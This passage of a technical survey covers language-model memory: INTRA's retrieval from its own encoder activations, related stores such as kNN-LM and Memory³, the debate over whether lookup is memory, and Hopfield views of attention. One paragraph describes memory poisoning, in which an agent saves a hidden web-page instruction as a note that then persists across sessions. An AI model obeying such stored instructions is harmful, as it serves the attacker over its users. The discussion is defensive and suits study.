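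## INTRA: searching and reusing the model's own activations

Titans and similar models store what they read by changing their weights. A model can instead save the activations it computes while reading and search them later. This adds no new memory to train, and because attention already compares queries with keys, the model may not need a separate retriever. Elad Hoffer and colleagues at Nvidia and the Technion argue for this approach in *Retrieval from Within* (May 2026), concluding that attention-based models "already possess a retrieval mechanism". Their system, INTRA (Intrinsic Retrieval via Attention), selects passages with the decoder's own queries and then answers from the same encodings it searched.

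### Earlier models that searched stored activations

kNN-LM, the system that RETRO slightly outperformed on Wikipedia text, is an early example. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a finished language model over a collection of text. For each position they saved a vector from the last layer as the key and the next word as the value. To predict a word, kNN-LM finds the 1,024 stored keys nearest to the model's current vector f. It then gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to

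Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f))

where d is the squared distance and the sum covers the retrieved entries whose value is y. This is a softmax over the retrieved entries. The final prediction averages these probabilities with the model's own, which had a weight of 75% in the main experiment.

kNN-LM lowered perplexity on Wikitext103 from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training, using a store made from the model's own training text. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens and given a store of 3 billion reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion. Some of kNN-LM's advantage does not come from memory, however. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of it without retrieval, by combining predictions from two vectors in the last layer.

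*Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) moved the search inside attention. One layer of its 12-layer model saves its keys and values as the model reads a long document. Later, each query in that layer finds the 32 stored keys with the highest scores and applies softmax to those alone. A trained gate for each head mixes the result with ordinary attention to recent text. Adding a memory of 8,192 tokens to a model with a context of 512 tokens lowered perplexity on long web pages from 17.20 to 14.42. On mathematics papers, performance continued to improve as the memory grew to 262,000 tokens. On formal proofs, the model retrieved the definitions of lemmas it was using.

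The memory drops its oldest entries when it is full, and it starts empty for each document. Old entries can also become stale during training, because the model's weights have changed since it computed them. LongMem, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory*, avoids stale entries by computing the stored keys and values with a 407-million-parameter model whose weights are frozen. The memory holds keys and values for up to 65,000 tokens, and a second network, half as deep, learns to search and read them.

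All three systems search vectors from a single layer, and the last two search only the model's recent input. INTRA combines queries from every layer of its decoder to search a fixed collection of documents.

### How INTRA answers a question

INTRA is built on T5Gemma2, an encoder-decoder with about 4 billion parameters in each half. Its evidence pool contains 759,000 chunks of Wikipedia text, or about 100 million tokens. The system works in four steps.

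1. **Encode.** Before any question arrives, the encoder processes each chunk separately and saves one vector of 2,560 numbers for each token.
2. **Form the queries.** BM25, the word-matching formula, picks ten chunks that share words with the question. The decoder processes the question followed by 64 retrieval tokens, with cross-attention to those ten chunks. The retrieval tokens are trained vectors that don't stand for any word. Their only purpose is to make the decoder compute queries that are useful for searching.
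3. **Score.** INTRA combines the retrieval tokens' queries from all layers and heads, using trained weights, and averages them into 16 vectors. It scores all 759,000 chunks against these vectors, so it can find chunks that BM25 missed.
4. **Answer.** The decoder generates the answer with cross-attention to the stored vectors of five chunks. Four are the highest-scoring chunks from step 3, and the fifth is BM25's first choice.

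INTRA uses the same stored vectors to search and to read, whereas RETRO searches with one frozen network and reads with another. INTRA also doesn't have to encode the selected text again.

### MaxSim compared with attention

Attention scores single tokens, but step 3 needs one score for a whole chunk. INTRA uses MaxSim, a formula from the 2020 retriever ColBERT. If the query vectors are u₁, u₂ and so on, and the chunk's vectors are v₁, v₂ and so on, then

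MaxSim(u, v) = Σₐ max_b (uₐ·v_b / √d)

MaxSim scores a chunk by finding the best-matching token for each query vector and adding up the scores of these matches. The scores are scaled dot products, as in attention. Attention uses softmax to turn them into weights and returns a weighted average of the values, while MaxSim keeps only the highest score for each query vector and returns a single number for ranking chunks.

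MaxSim and attention can rank chunks differently. Suppose a single query vector scores 2, 1 and 0 with the three tokens of chunk A, and 1.5 with each of the three tokens of chunk B. MaxSim ranks A first, by 2 to 1.5. But if the decoder attended to all six tokens, B would get 55% of the weight, because it has three fairly good matches. Multiplying every score by five would sharpen the attention and give A 80%. MaxSim therefore tends to match attention's ranking when attention is sharp, but when attention is more spread out, MaxSim favours a single strong match over several fairly good ones.

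To save computation, INTRA averages the roughly 130 token vectors of each chunk into seven and applies MaxSim to those, rather than comparing its queries with every token. This reduces accuracy. In one comparison, INTRA found all the evidence for 59.9% of HotPotQA questions with the averaged vectors and 71.2% with all the token vectors.

### One store for every layer

A decoder normally can't use the same keys in every layer, because each layer and head computes its keys with a different matrix. INTRA avoids this by changing the order of multiplication. Let the rows of E be the stored vectors and let W be the key matrix of one head. Its keys are K = EW, so its scores for a query q are

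q Kᵀ = q (EW)ᵀ = q (Wᵀ Eᵀ) = (q Wᵀ) Eᵀ

The head can therefore multiply its query by Wᵀ and compare the result directly with E. In a small example, the stored vector e is (1, 2), the query q is (1, −1), and the matrix W has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The usual method computes the key eW = (3, 2), whose dot product with q is 3 − 2 = 1. Multiplying the query by Wᵀ instead gives qWᵀ = (1, 0), whose dot product with e is also 1. Each head still has its own W, but W now affects only the query, so all heads in all layers can share E. INTRA also computes the values from E, but only for the chunks it has selected.

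Hoffer and colleagues call this technique novel, but *Unlimiformer* (Bertsch, Alon and colleagues, 2023) had already described the same rearrangement. INTRA's version also moves a learned scaling factor to the query side. Unlimiformer lets each cross-attention head of an existing encoder-decoder pick tokens from an input of up to 500,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues point out that Memorizing Transformers needed a separate store for each layer and head, so Wu and colleagues added memory to only one layer.

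Attending only to the best matches can come close to attending to everything, an argument that *Human-inspired Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (2024) sets out for key-value caches. If the selected tokens would have received a share p of the full attention weight, then

full read = p × (read over selected tokens) + (1 − p) × (read over the rest)

In Bertsch and colleagues' preliminary tests, p, the share of attention weight on the retrieved tokens, was above 0.99, so leaving out the other tokens changed little. INTRA doesn't guarantee such a high share, because it selects chunks by MaxSim over averaged vectors, using queries trained for search. Small weights on each of 100 million tokens could also add up to a large share of the total.

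The shared store keeps the memory's size manageable. At one byte per number, each token takes 2,560 bytes, so a billion tokens take about 2.5 terabytes. Storing separate keys and values for all 34 decoder layers would take 27 times as much, or about 70 terabytes. The experiments used two bytes per number, which comes to 512 gigabytes for the pool of 100 million tokens. INTRA's store is still large compared with those used for text retrieval. RETRO's index, for example, takes only about 53 bytes per token.

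In return, the decoder starts its answer sooner. With 20 chunks selected, INTRA produced its first token in 34 milliseconds, compared with 103 for a system that encoded the text again and 38 for one that had saved all keys and values in advance. With five chunks, the system with saved keys and values was slightly faster than INTRA. After the first token, INTRA generates each token a little more slowly because its rearranged queries are longer. Over a 128-token answer based on 20 chunks, INTRA was slightly slower than encoding the text again. None of these times include the search.

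### Results on four sets of questions

Hoffer and colleagues compared INTRA with eight other retrieval methods. Each method supplied five chunks to the same T5Gemma2 decoder, so only the choice of chunks differed. The questions in HotPotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue are multi-hop, meaning they require facts from more than one passage. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

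| Retrieval method | HotPotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.5 | 41.7 | 7.7 | 43.4 | 33.3 |
| MaxSim with the encoded question | 40.7 | 41.6 | 10.1 | 48.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 40.3 | 46.0 | 12.7 | 54.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B with a reranker | 41.6 | 46.8 | 13.3 | 55.1 | 39.2 |
| INTRA | 48.8 | 52.3 | 13.9 | 53.7 | 42.2 |

INTRA averaged three points higher than the best baseline, which pairs an embedding model with a second model that reorders its results. Nearly all the gain came from HotPotQA and 2Wiki. On MuSiQue, INTRA's lead was within the margin of error. It scored slightly below the baseline on Natural Questions, where one passage is often enough to answer a question.

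The differences in retrieval were larger. INTRA's top five chunks included all the evidence for 70.1% of HotPotQA questions, compared with 54.8% for the best baseline. On 2Wiki the figures were 50.2% and 35.4%. When the pool was enlarged to all of Wikipedia (21 million chunks and 3 billion tokens), INTRA also found complete evidence more often than the baselines on all three multi-hop sets. This check is important because two thirds of the chunks in the smaller pool were evidence for some question in the data, which is unusual. However, Hoffer and colleagues reported only retrieval for the larger pool, not answer quality.

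#### Bridge questions

Many HotPotQA questions have a bridge passage that leads to another passage with the answer. If a question asks where the director of a film was born, the bridge is the passage about the film, which names the director. The passage about the director contains the answer but may share few words with the question.

On 5,288 questions with two clearly separate passages, Hoffer and colleagues compared INTRA with NV-ColEmbed-v2, a retriever that also uses MaxSim. These are the percentages of questions for which the top ten chunks included the passage:

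| Passage | NV-ColEmbed-v2 | INTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 91.1 | 84.0 |
| Passage with the answer | 61.9 | 73.9 |
| Both | 54.3 | 64.1 |

INTRA was worse at finding the bridge but much better at finding the answer. A likely reason is that the ten BM25 chunks in step 2 often include the bridge, so the decoder has already processed the director's name when it computes its queries. The original Memory Network similarly added the first sentence it found to the cue for its second search.

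Hoffer and colleagues also removed selected chunks one at a time to see how much the answers depended on each. Removing INTRA's top chunk lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while removing any chunk ranked sixth to tenth made no measurable difference. The scores are less reliable for ranking the evidence passages against each other. When INTRA found both evidence passages, it gave the higher score to the one that mattered more in only 47.3% of cases, slightly less than chance.

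#### Other models as readers

If INTRA finds what its own decoder needs, that decoder should benefit most from its choices. Hoffer and colleagues tested this by giving the selected chunks to six other language models. For each model, they measured how far INTRA's chunks raised accuracy from its level with random chunks towards its level with complete evidence:

gap closed = (INTRA − random) / (complete − random)

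If a model scores 20% with random chunks, 60% with complete evidence and 44% with INTRA's chunks, it has closed 60% of the gap between the first two scores. T5Gemma2 closed 60.2% of the gap on average, and the other models closed between 51.2% and 58.8%. Qwen3.5-9B had the second-highest average and did better than T5Gemma2 on Natural Questions.

This is weak evidence that sharing a model for search and reading helps. The lead over Qwen3.5-9B is only 1.4 points, and T5Gemma2 had an advantage because its decoder had trained on questions from the same four datasets. The other models benefited almost as much, although they share none of INTRA's vectors. A good separate retriever would probably produce the same pattern.

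### How much of the retriever was already there

INTRA keeps the encoder and decoder frozen while it learns to search. It trains only about 164,000 numbers in the retrieval tokens and 272 weights for combining layers and heads, a tiny fraction of the model's billions of parameters. This supports the claim that the model already contains most of what retrieval requires, although the search also depends on several additions.

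INTRA needs an earlier round of retrieval to supply its first set of chunks. Without that set, the share of HotPotQA questions with complete evidence fell from 70.1% to 40.7%, and exact answers fell from 48.8% to 38.2%, below what BM25 achieves by itself. The earlier round doesn't require a separate retriever such as BM25, because choosing the first set by comparing the encoded question with the encoded chunks worked about as well, though it took more computation.

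The retrieval tokens also learn from labels that mark the correct chunks for each question, like those the first Memory Network needed. Hoffer and colleagues trained the tokens on all four datasets. They describe no such training for the embedding models in the comparison, although those models were originally trained on data that included HotPotQA and Natural Questions. Some of INTRA's lead may therefore come from training on the same kinds of questions.

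The released T5Gemma2 could not answer questions, so before the retrieval experiments Hoffer and colleagues trained its decoder on a large question-answering collection and then on the four datasets, keeping the encoder frozen. This taught the decoder to answer from separately encoded chunks, and it may also have made its queries better suited to finding them. The decoder is frozen in the retrieval experiments, but it has already been adapted to the task.

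Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval as Attention*, tested a model without such preparation. They processed questions and documents separately with the first half of the encoder of T5, an older encoder-decoder, and used the next layer's attention scores to measure relevance. The scores from only four of 24 heads correlated meaningfully with the correct documents. In a search of Wikipedia, the best head found a correct passage in its top ten for 43.5% of questions, compared with 55.5% for BM25. Jiang and colleagues suspected that attention trained on texts of 512 or 1,024 tokens doesn't learn to pick out relevant documents from among millions.

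They then trained the whole model on questions and answers, without labels for the correct documents. The training pushed the attention scores used for search to match how much the decoder attended to each document when producing the answer. The model matched or slightly beat strong retrievers trained separately. The two studies suggest that pretraining gives attention some ability to retrieve from a large collection, but that attention becomes competitive only after further training.

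INTRA also works only with encoder-decoders, while most current language models are decoder-only. In an encoder-decoder, every decoder layer attends to the same encoder output, so they can all use one store. In a decoder-only model, each layer computes its keys from the output of the layer below. *On The Adaptation of Unlimiformer for Decoder-Only Transformers* (2024) found that these layers cannot share a single store. It built a separate store for each layer with retrieval, and used retrieval in at most three layers to limit the computing resources needed.

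### Designs for decoder-only models

Other systems make a store practical for decoder-only models by compressing what they save. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Memory³*, trained a model with 2.4 billion parameters to read saved keys and values for 110 million passages of up to 128 tokens. The complete keys and values would take 7.17 petabytes. Yang and colleagues reduced this by a factor of 160:

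- Only half of the layers use the memory, which saves a factor of 2.
- Groups of five query heads share their keys and values, which saves a factor of 5.
- Each head keeps only the 8 tokens out of 128 that receive the most attention within the passage, which saves a factor of 16.

The store takes 45.9 terabytes, or 4.02 terabytes with further compression of the vectors. Without that further compression, it uses about 3,500 bytes per token of the original text, even though each head discards 15 of every 16 tokens. INTRA saves space by sharing one vector between layers, so it can keep every token at the same precision in 5,120 bytes each.

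Memory³ uses a separate embedding model, rather than its own attention, to select five passages after every 64 tokens. The main model then reads them. Yang and colleagues remark that searching with the main model's own vectors would be ideal, since these should capture what it needs better than any outside component could.

*MSA* searches from within a decoder-only model, but it adds new matrices to the upper half of the layers to compute special queries and keys for choosing documents. The model averages the keys and values over each block of 64 tokens, which reduces the store for 100 million tokens to 169 gigabytes. Training the whole model, including the new matrices, took 159 billion tokens of text and labels for the correct documents. On nine sets of questions, with a language model grading the answers from 0 to 5, *MSA* averaged 3.76, compared with 3.37 for the best conventional system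 built on the same 4-billion-parameter model.

After choosing documents, the model generates their identifiers, and the system pastes the original text into the context. Without this step, the average score on four of the sets fell from 3.69 to 2.33, so the compressed memory alone was not enough for good answers. The averaged keys and values seem to work well as an index but poorly as a replacement for the text. INTRA compresses in a similar way for its search, but its decoder reads the full set of token vectors.

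Ju, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Capsules*, store single facts instead of passages. A frozen model extracts statements such as "SFTSV infection causes fever" from documents, then computes keys and values for each one. To answer a question, the system selects relevant facts by following links in a graph, not by attention, and places their keys and values in the cache. It also adds the original sentences to the prompt, so the stored activations supplement the text.

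MemOnce, by Nie and colleagues, is the closest decoder-only equivalent to INTRA's single store. It divides the history into segments and saves only the last eighth of each segment's final-layer vectors, on the reasoning that later tokens have already gathered information from earlier ones. When new input arrives, MemOnce retrieves relevant vectors once, and small trained networks turn them into keys and values for each attention layer. This lets one store serve layers that need different keys, but it requires training a separate network for each layer.

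Nie and colleagues added MemOnce to Qwen3.5-4B and tested it on five sets of questions about long histories. It averaged 60.1%, against 54.3% when the same model had the whole history in its context. The gain was largest with a million tokens of history (48.0% against 33.6%), but the full context did slightly better on one set with about 21,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the part of the memory held on the graphics processor was 1,313 times smaller than the original model's cache. The full store grows with the history, but it can be kept in main memory or on a disk.

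| System | What it stores | What selects the items | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | one encoder vector per token | decoder queries, with trained retrieval tokens | the stored vectors |
| Memory³ | keys and values for a few tokens per passage | a separate embedding model | the stored keys and values |
| *MSA* | averaged keys and values | added matrices in the upper layers | the averages, then the original text |
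| Knowledge Capsules | keys and values for extracted facts | a search through a graph | the stored keys and values, plus the original sentences |
| MemOnce | final-layer vectors for an eighth of the tokens | a trained comparison, once per input | keys and values computed from the stored vectors |

All five methods reuse activations, but only INTRA selects what to reuse with the queries of the decoder's existing attention. The others select it using an outside search or parts added and trained to do so.

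### A learned store and a reused one

Titans and INTRA both keep information outside the attention window, but adding more causes different problems in each. A Titans memory has a fixed size, so storing a new pair can alter what it returns for older ones, as in the worked example with two overlapping keys. Adding a chunk to INTRA's pool leaves the existing vectors unchanged, but it takes up another 2,560 bytes per token and adds a candidate to every later search. INTRA can still fail to retrieve an old chunk if enough newer ones score higher.

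Updating a fact also works differently. If one sentence puts Bill in the kitchen and a later one puts him in the garden, a Titans memory may give both the same key, and the new location then tends to replace the old one. A store of reused activations keeps both sentences. INTRA encodes its chunks separately and doesn't record their order, so if the search returns both sentences, the decoder can tell which is current only from clues in the text, such as dates. An owner can delete a single chunk from this store, as in RETRO's, but a Titans memory has no separate entry to delete.

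A reused store also depends on the model that produced it. A new version of the encoder would need to process the whole collection again, as happened with REALM's search keys. Titans avoids this reprocessing because it builds a new memory from the text it is processing.

No published experiment compares INTRA with Titans directly. Nie and colleagues left Titans out of their tests because it has no official code and their own version trained unstably. They tested Metis and δ-Mem, which also compress history into a fixed-size state, at MemOnce's 4-billion-parameter scale. Even after being retrained for a fair comparison, the two methods averaged 31.8% and 30.0% on the five memory tests, about half of MemOnce's score. The tests mostly require recalling details from earlier conversations, which favours a store that can keep growing.

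## The objection that looking up stored context is not memory

Most of those memory tests reward a system for returning a detail from an earlier conversation. Some researchers object that a system can do this without having a memory. In their view, experience changes a person who remembers it, whereas giving a language model more notes to search leaves the model itself unchanged. The objection mainly concerns agents, which are language models that work on tasks over many steps and often many sessions. Agents commonly store documents, notes and past conversations outside the model, search them when needed, and put the results in their context.

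### The case against lookup

The sceptics' argument has four premises:

1. The agent's weights stay frozen during use, so new experience changes only the store.
2. A search returns stored cases that resemble the current one, so it helps most when the store contains a similar case.
3. Expertise depends on general rules that also apply to unfamiliar cases, and training can put such rules into the weights.
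4. A frozen model can sometimes work out a rule from examples in its context, but only if its earlier training prepared it to, and the rule is lost when the context is cleared.

They conclude that an agent could fill its store for years without getting better at new kinds of problem.

The formal version is about combinations. Suppose a field has k basic concepts, such as drugs, and the task is to predict what happens when any two are combined. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the store holds the right answer for n of them. The agent gets all of those right. For the other pairs, it gets at most a share a right, however useful the stored examples it reads. Its overall accuracy is then at most

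(n + (N − n)a) / N

To reach a target accuracy T that is higher than a, it needs

n ≥ N(T − a) / (1 − a)

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If a is 20% and the target is 90%, the store must hold at least 4,332 of them. With 1,000 concepts it must hold about 437,000 pairs, because the requirement grows with the square of the number of concepts.

A learner that changes its weights can need far fewer examples. By a standard theorem of statistical learning, the number it needs depends on how complex the rule is, not on how many concepts there are. Suppose the concepts are numbers, and the rule is to multiply two of them, add an unknown constant c and take the remainder after dividing by 101. If 3 and 5 give 22, then c must be 7. From this one example, the learner can work out the answer for every other pair. For 10 and 12, it multiplies to get 120, adds 7 to get 127, and takes the remainder,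 26.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on *a*. If *a* is 80%, the store needs 2,475 pairs, and if *a* is 90%, it needs none. The theorem gives the number of pairs needed if a model generalises poorly from what it reads, but it doesn't prove that lookup can't generalise. Only experiments can show whether a model does generalise poorly.

The comparison also gives the learner an advantage, because the theorem assumes that it chooses from a limited set of rules that includes the right one. In the example, the learner is told that the answer is a product plus a constant, so it only has to find c. A frozen model with the same hint in its context could find c from the same example, if it can do the arithmetic. Fine-tuning a real language model on that one example would not confine the model to rules of this form.

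Sceptics also appeal to a theory from neuroscience, complementary learning systems. As Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, describe it, the hippocampus records new experiences quickly, while the neocortex learns general knowledge slowly. Replaying the records gradually transfers important information to the slower system without disrupting what it already knows. Sceptics point out that most agents have a counterpart only to the hippocampus, and they propose regularly training the weights on selected records. (Titans also changes weights during use, but mainly to carry information through a long text.)

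The theory supports this proposal but not the claim that lookup isn't memory. Under the theory, the records in the hippocampus are also memories, so an agent with only that half would still have memory, though an incomplete one.

### Whether lookup prevents generalisation

If the sceptics are right, a model should generalise better from facts in its weights than from the same facts in its context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with invented facts that the model could not already know. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the facts or put them in its context.

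One set paired fictional celebrities with descriptions, such as the director of a made-up film. The model was fine-tuned on text that gave the name first, then had to choose the name when shown the description. It got almost none right, because it preferred names it had seen as answers in training. With the facts in its context, the model got nearly all right. It also did much better with context than with fine-tuning on syllogisms, such as inferring "All troff are yomp" from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".

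A preliminary experiment came closest to the sceptics' theorem. It used an invented procedure, similar to taking a derivative, and reserved some combinations of the procedure's rules for the test. The model again did better with the examples in context, especially when there were few.

Context's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects. It almost disappeared when the model had only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest. Fine-tuning improved greatly when Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out reversals and other inferences from the facts and added these to the training data. With these additions, it did better than context in many cases. Weights can evidently store such inferences, but ordinary fine-tuning often fails to produce them.

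A sceptic can answer that the model learned to reverse statements and combine premises in pretraining, and that the context only let it use those abilities. This is probably true, but the fine-tuned model had the same pretraining and still failed. If the sceptic is right, *a* can also be high for a capable model, in which case the theorem requires little or nothing of the store. The experiments used essentially one model, so the size of the effect may differ in others.

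*Latent learning* offers an explanation. Psychologists use the term for learning something that has no present use but may help later, as when a rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty explores a maze and, once hungry, goes straight to the food. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" prepares a model to say whom Plato taught, but not necessarily who taught Aristotle. If the model retrieves the original sentence, it can use it to answer either question.

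Lampinen and colleagues tested this idea with an "oracle" that always supplied a relevant past experience. It improved results on many of their tests, which ranged from reversed statements to navigation. However, using an oracle avoids the difficult problem of finding the right experience, and the models needed suitable training before they could use what it supplied. Lampinen and colleagues agree with the sceptics that learning in weights is good at combining many experiences to generalise across related tasks. They expect retrieval to help mainly when a new task needs a specific detail that earlier tasks did not.

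#### Weights as a form of lookup

The contrast between finding similar cases and applying a rule is also less sharp than the second and third premises suggest. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, revived a result from the 1960s about linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network. Gradient descent changes such a matrix by adding one term for each training input, so its output for a new input x is

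Wx = W₀x + Σ eₜ(xₜ·x)

W₀ is the matrix before training, xₜ is a training input, and eₜ is the correction that training made in response to it. The sum is attention without softmax, with the training inputs as keys, the corrections as values, and x as the query.

In the 2×2 memory from the section on Titans, for example, the two updates had the corrections (2, 1) and (−1.2, 0.4). The key (1, 0) has dot products of 1 and 0.6 with the two stored keys, so the formula gives 1 × (2, 1) + 0.6 × (−1.2, 0.4) = (1.28, 1.24), the same vector that the updated matrix returned.

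A trained layer therefore also responds according to how similar a new input is to earlier ones, so the form of lookup alone doesn't imply a failure to generalise. But the result covers only one layer at a time. A deep network also learns how to represent its inputs, which determines what counts as similar, and the values it stores are corrections rather than facts. As a result, two systems with the same formula can generalise very differently.

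#### Storing rules instead of cases

A store can also contain rules. In the arithmetic example, one note with the instruction "multiply, add 7, take the remainder after dividing by 101" covers all 4,950 pairs. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves each working routine as a short program. Voyager finds these programs by their descriptions and combines them for new tasks.

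The theorem is about the number of stored answers, so it doesn't cover such a store. The model still has to write a correct rule and know how to apply it, and both abilities come from its weights. Some skills, such as recognising a voice, are also hard to write down.

### A separate interface

Zhoubian and colleagues make a narrower objection when they class the key-value cache as implicit memory. They reserve "explicit" memory for a distinct store with its own operations for finding and changing its contents, and the cache has no such operations. StreamingLLM discards old entries, but they still class it as implicit because it follows a fixed rule that keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones.

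They accept that attention reads by content, and even describe it as a "content-addressable transient working memory". But they argue that reading by content is not enough to make a store independent.

The boundary is hard to draw consistently. kNN-LM counts as explicit because its store is separate from the model and holds words from a text collection. Memorizing Transformers and LongMem are borderline because they have a separate search but store keys and values that the model computes. But kNN-LM's keys are also activations. The survey also counts the experts in a mixture-of-experts model as explicit memory, because a router selects among them, but leaves out ordinary feed-forward layers, whose weights come from the same kind of training. The classification therefore depends on both what a component stores and how the model selects and uses it.

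### A life cycle

Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, define memory by how a system manages stored items over time. It has to decide what to store and in what form, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. By this standard, a long context window provides capacity and a retriever provides access, but a system can have both without a reliable long-term memory.

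Du expresses a similar idea as a formula for an agent's memory M after each step:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here x is the input, a is the agent's action, o is the feedback from its surroundings, r is any reward, and U is the operation that updates the memory. In an ordinary key-value cache, U only adds entries. Du argues that a well-designed U should also summarise, remove duplicates, resolve contradictions and sometimes delete. For example, if a user corrects the format of a date three times, U might replace the three records with a note that this user prefers the day first.

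By this definition, attention is only the reading step of a memory, and the memory belongs to the whole system, including the software around the model. The original Memory Network would hardly qualify as a memory, because it added sentences but never revised them.

More active management of memory is not always better. Du warns that repeated summaries tend to lose rare details, such as an instruction never to call a production database directly. Han and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in writing to memory. Saving everything accumulates noise and private data, while saving selectively can miss a fact that becomes important later. The research on latent learning makes the risk of missing such a fact more serious, since it concerns information whose use nobody could see when it arrived. Keeping the original records alongside the summaries would reduce that risk, though it would take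 more storage and leave more private data to protect.

### Saving a cache to disk

These definitions classify a saved cache differently. Suppose a program writes a conversation's keys and values to disk and loads them a month later. Han and colleagues normally classify a cache as working memory, but they count it as long-term memory when a system stores, retrieves and reuses it across sessions. Zhoubian and colleagues treat persistence as separate from whether memory is implicit or explicit, so saving the cache would not by itself give it an independent interface. The sceptics would still call it context, because the weights haven't changed.

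Loading a saved cache only lets the model skip reprocessing the original conversation. Anyone who counts the cache as memory because it lasts should therefore also count a saved transcript that a program pastes into the prompt.

The transcript is easier to correct than the cache. If the conversation wrongly places Bill in the kitchen, deleting the cache entries for that sentence can leave traces of it in the entries for later tokens. To remove the error completely, the program has to edit the text and recompute the cache from that point. Systems such as INTRA avoid this problem between chunks because they encode each chunk separately.

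### Correcting and deleting what a system remembers

Defenders of external stores also have a practical argument, which is that mistakes in them are easier to correct. Han and colleagues find that stores outside the model best support tracing where an item came from, controlling access to it and recording its deletion, and that weights support these least. Methods such as ROME can edit a fact in the weights, but it is harder than in an external store to confine the change to that fact or to prove that the old information is gone.

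Sceptics reply that an external store also preserves attacks. If an agent saves a hidden instruction from a web page as a note, the note can affect every later session that retrieves it. Suppose each contact with outside text has an independent 0.1% chance of adding such a note. After 1,000 contacts, the chance that the store contains at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent without a lasting store would face the same attacks, but their effects would normally end with the session.

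Training on the agent's records would not solve this, because it could move the harmful instruction into the weights. The sceptics therefore want to record the source of all training material and keep earlier versions of the weights. Restoring an earlier version would remove the instruction along with everything else the model had learned since. Someone who finds the instruction in a note can delete that note without removing anything else.

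### Which disagreements are verbal

The dispute over the word "memory" comes down to which of these properties it requires:

| | Cache during a response | Saved cache | Searchable documents | Managed notes | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a cue bring back stored information? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it last between sessions? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is it easy to change one item alone? | no | no | yes | yes | no |
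| Does the system revise old items itself? | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Does experience change the weights? | no | no | no | no | yes |

Someone who requires only the first property will call all five memory, and someone who requires the last will accept only the weights.

Psychology gives some support to the broader use of "memory". Gershman and colleagues note that classical models explain recall as matching a cue with stored patterns. They also argue that people forget mainly because they can't find what they have stored, rather than because it is gone. On this account, looking something up is a central part of remembering. But a theory of how people recall events doesn't show that they acquire skills in the same way, so it doesn't resolve the sceptics' main concern.

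Researchers could test that concern by giving an agent a set of concepts one at a time over many sessions, then posing problems that combine them in new ways. The sceptics expect a model with frozen weights to do no better after 100 sessions than after ten, and a model that trains on its experience to improve. If the frozen model also improves because it has written better rules in its notes, the sceptics' fourth premise is too strong. The experiments with Gemini don't settle this, because the model received all the facts at once.

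Another test is whether a system can use a corrected fact. It should give the new answer when asked directly, when the question reverses the relation, and when the answer depends on combining the fact with another. The results on fictional celebrities suggest that a model fine-tuned only on the new statement would often fail the reversed question. A model that retrieves the statement should do better, as long as the search finds it without also returning the outdated version.

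## Whether a weighted average counts as lookup

Even someone who accepts stored context as memory can doubt that attention looks anything up in it. Looking up a name in a phone book gives one person's number, but attention returns a weighted average of all the stored values, which may not match any of them.

Attention averages vectors, which can preserve more information than averaging phone numbers would. If a and b are perpendicular values of equal length, the mixture 0.6a + 0.4b still contains both, and a later layer can recover either with a dot product. This works for a few values at a time, but a mixture of thousands keeps little detail about any of them. How much detail survives therefore depends largely on how concentrated the weights are. Two mathematical accounts of attention treat this concentration differently, one describing attention as recall and the other as statistical estimation.

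### Attention as recall from a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network stores a set of vectors, called patterns, and recovers one of them from a damaged copy. It assigns an energy to every state, with low points near the stored patterns, and changes its state step by step to lower the energy. John Hopfield's 1982 version keeps all the patterns in one matrix, and its capacity grows only in proportion to their length. If small errors are acceptable, it can store about 0.138d patterns of d numbers each, or about nine for d = 64.

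Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a version with continuous states. If ξ is the state and x₁, x₂ and so on are the patterns, its energy, apart from a constant, is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ

The first term is low when the state closely matches at least one pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. If the patterns are the rows of a matrix X, this update lowers the energy until it settles:

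new ξ = softmax(β ξXᵀ) X

With β = 1/√d, the modern Hopfield update is the attention formula, with the state as the query and the patterns as both keys and values. A transformer computes its queries, keys and values with three separate matrices, so it returns something associated with the best match rather than a cleaned-up copy of it. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) therefore limits the exact equivalence to a single head whose matrices leave their input unchanged. A transformer layer also performs the update only once, but Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update is enough if the patterns are well separated.

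They also proved that the network can store far more than Hopfield's. For random patterns of equal length, and with a probability of at most p that the guarantee fails, it can store at least

N = √p · c^((d − 1)/4)

patterns, where c depends mainly on β and on the patterns' length. Capacity therefore grows exponentially with d. In one of their examples, β is 1, the patterns have length 3√(d − 1), p is 0.001 and d is 20. The formula then guarantees only seven patterns, but with the same settings and d = 64 it guarantees about 1.7 million.

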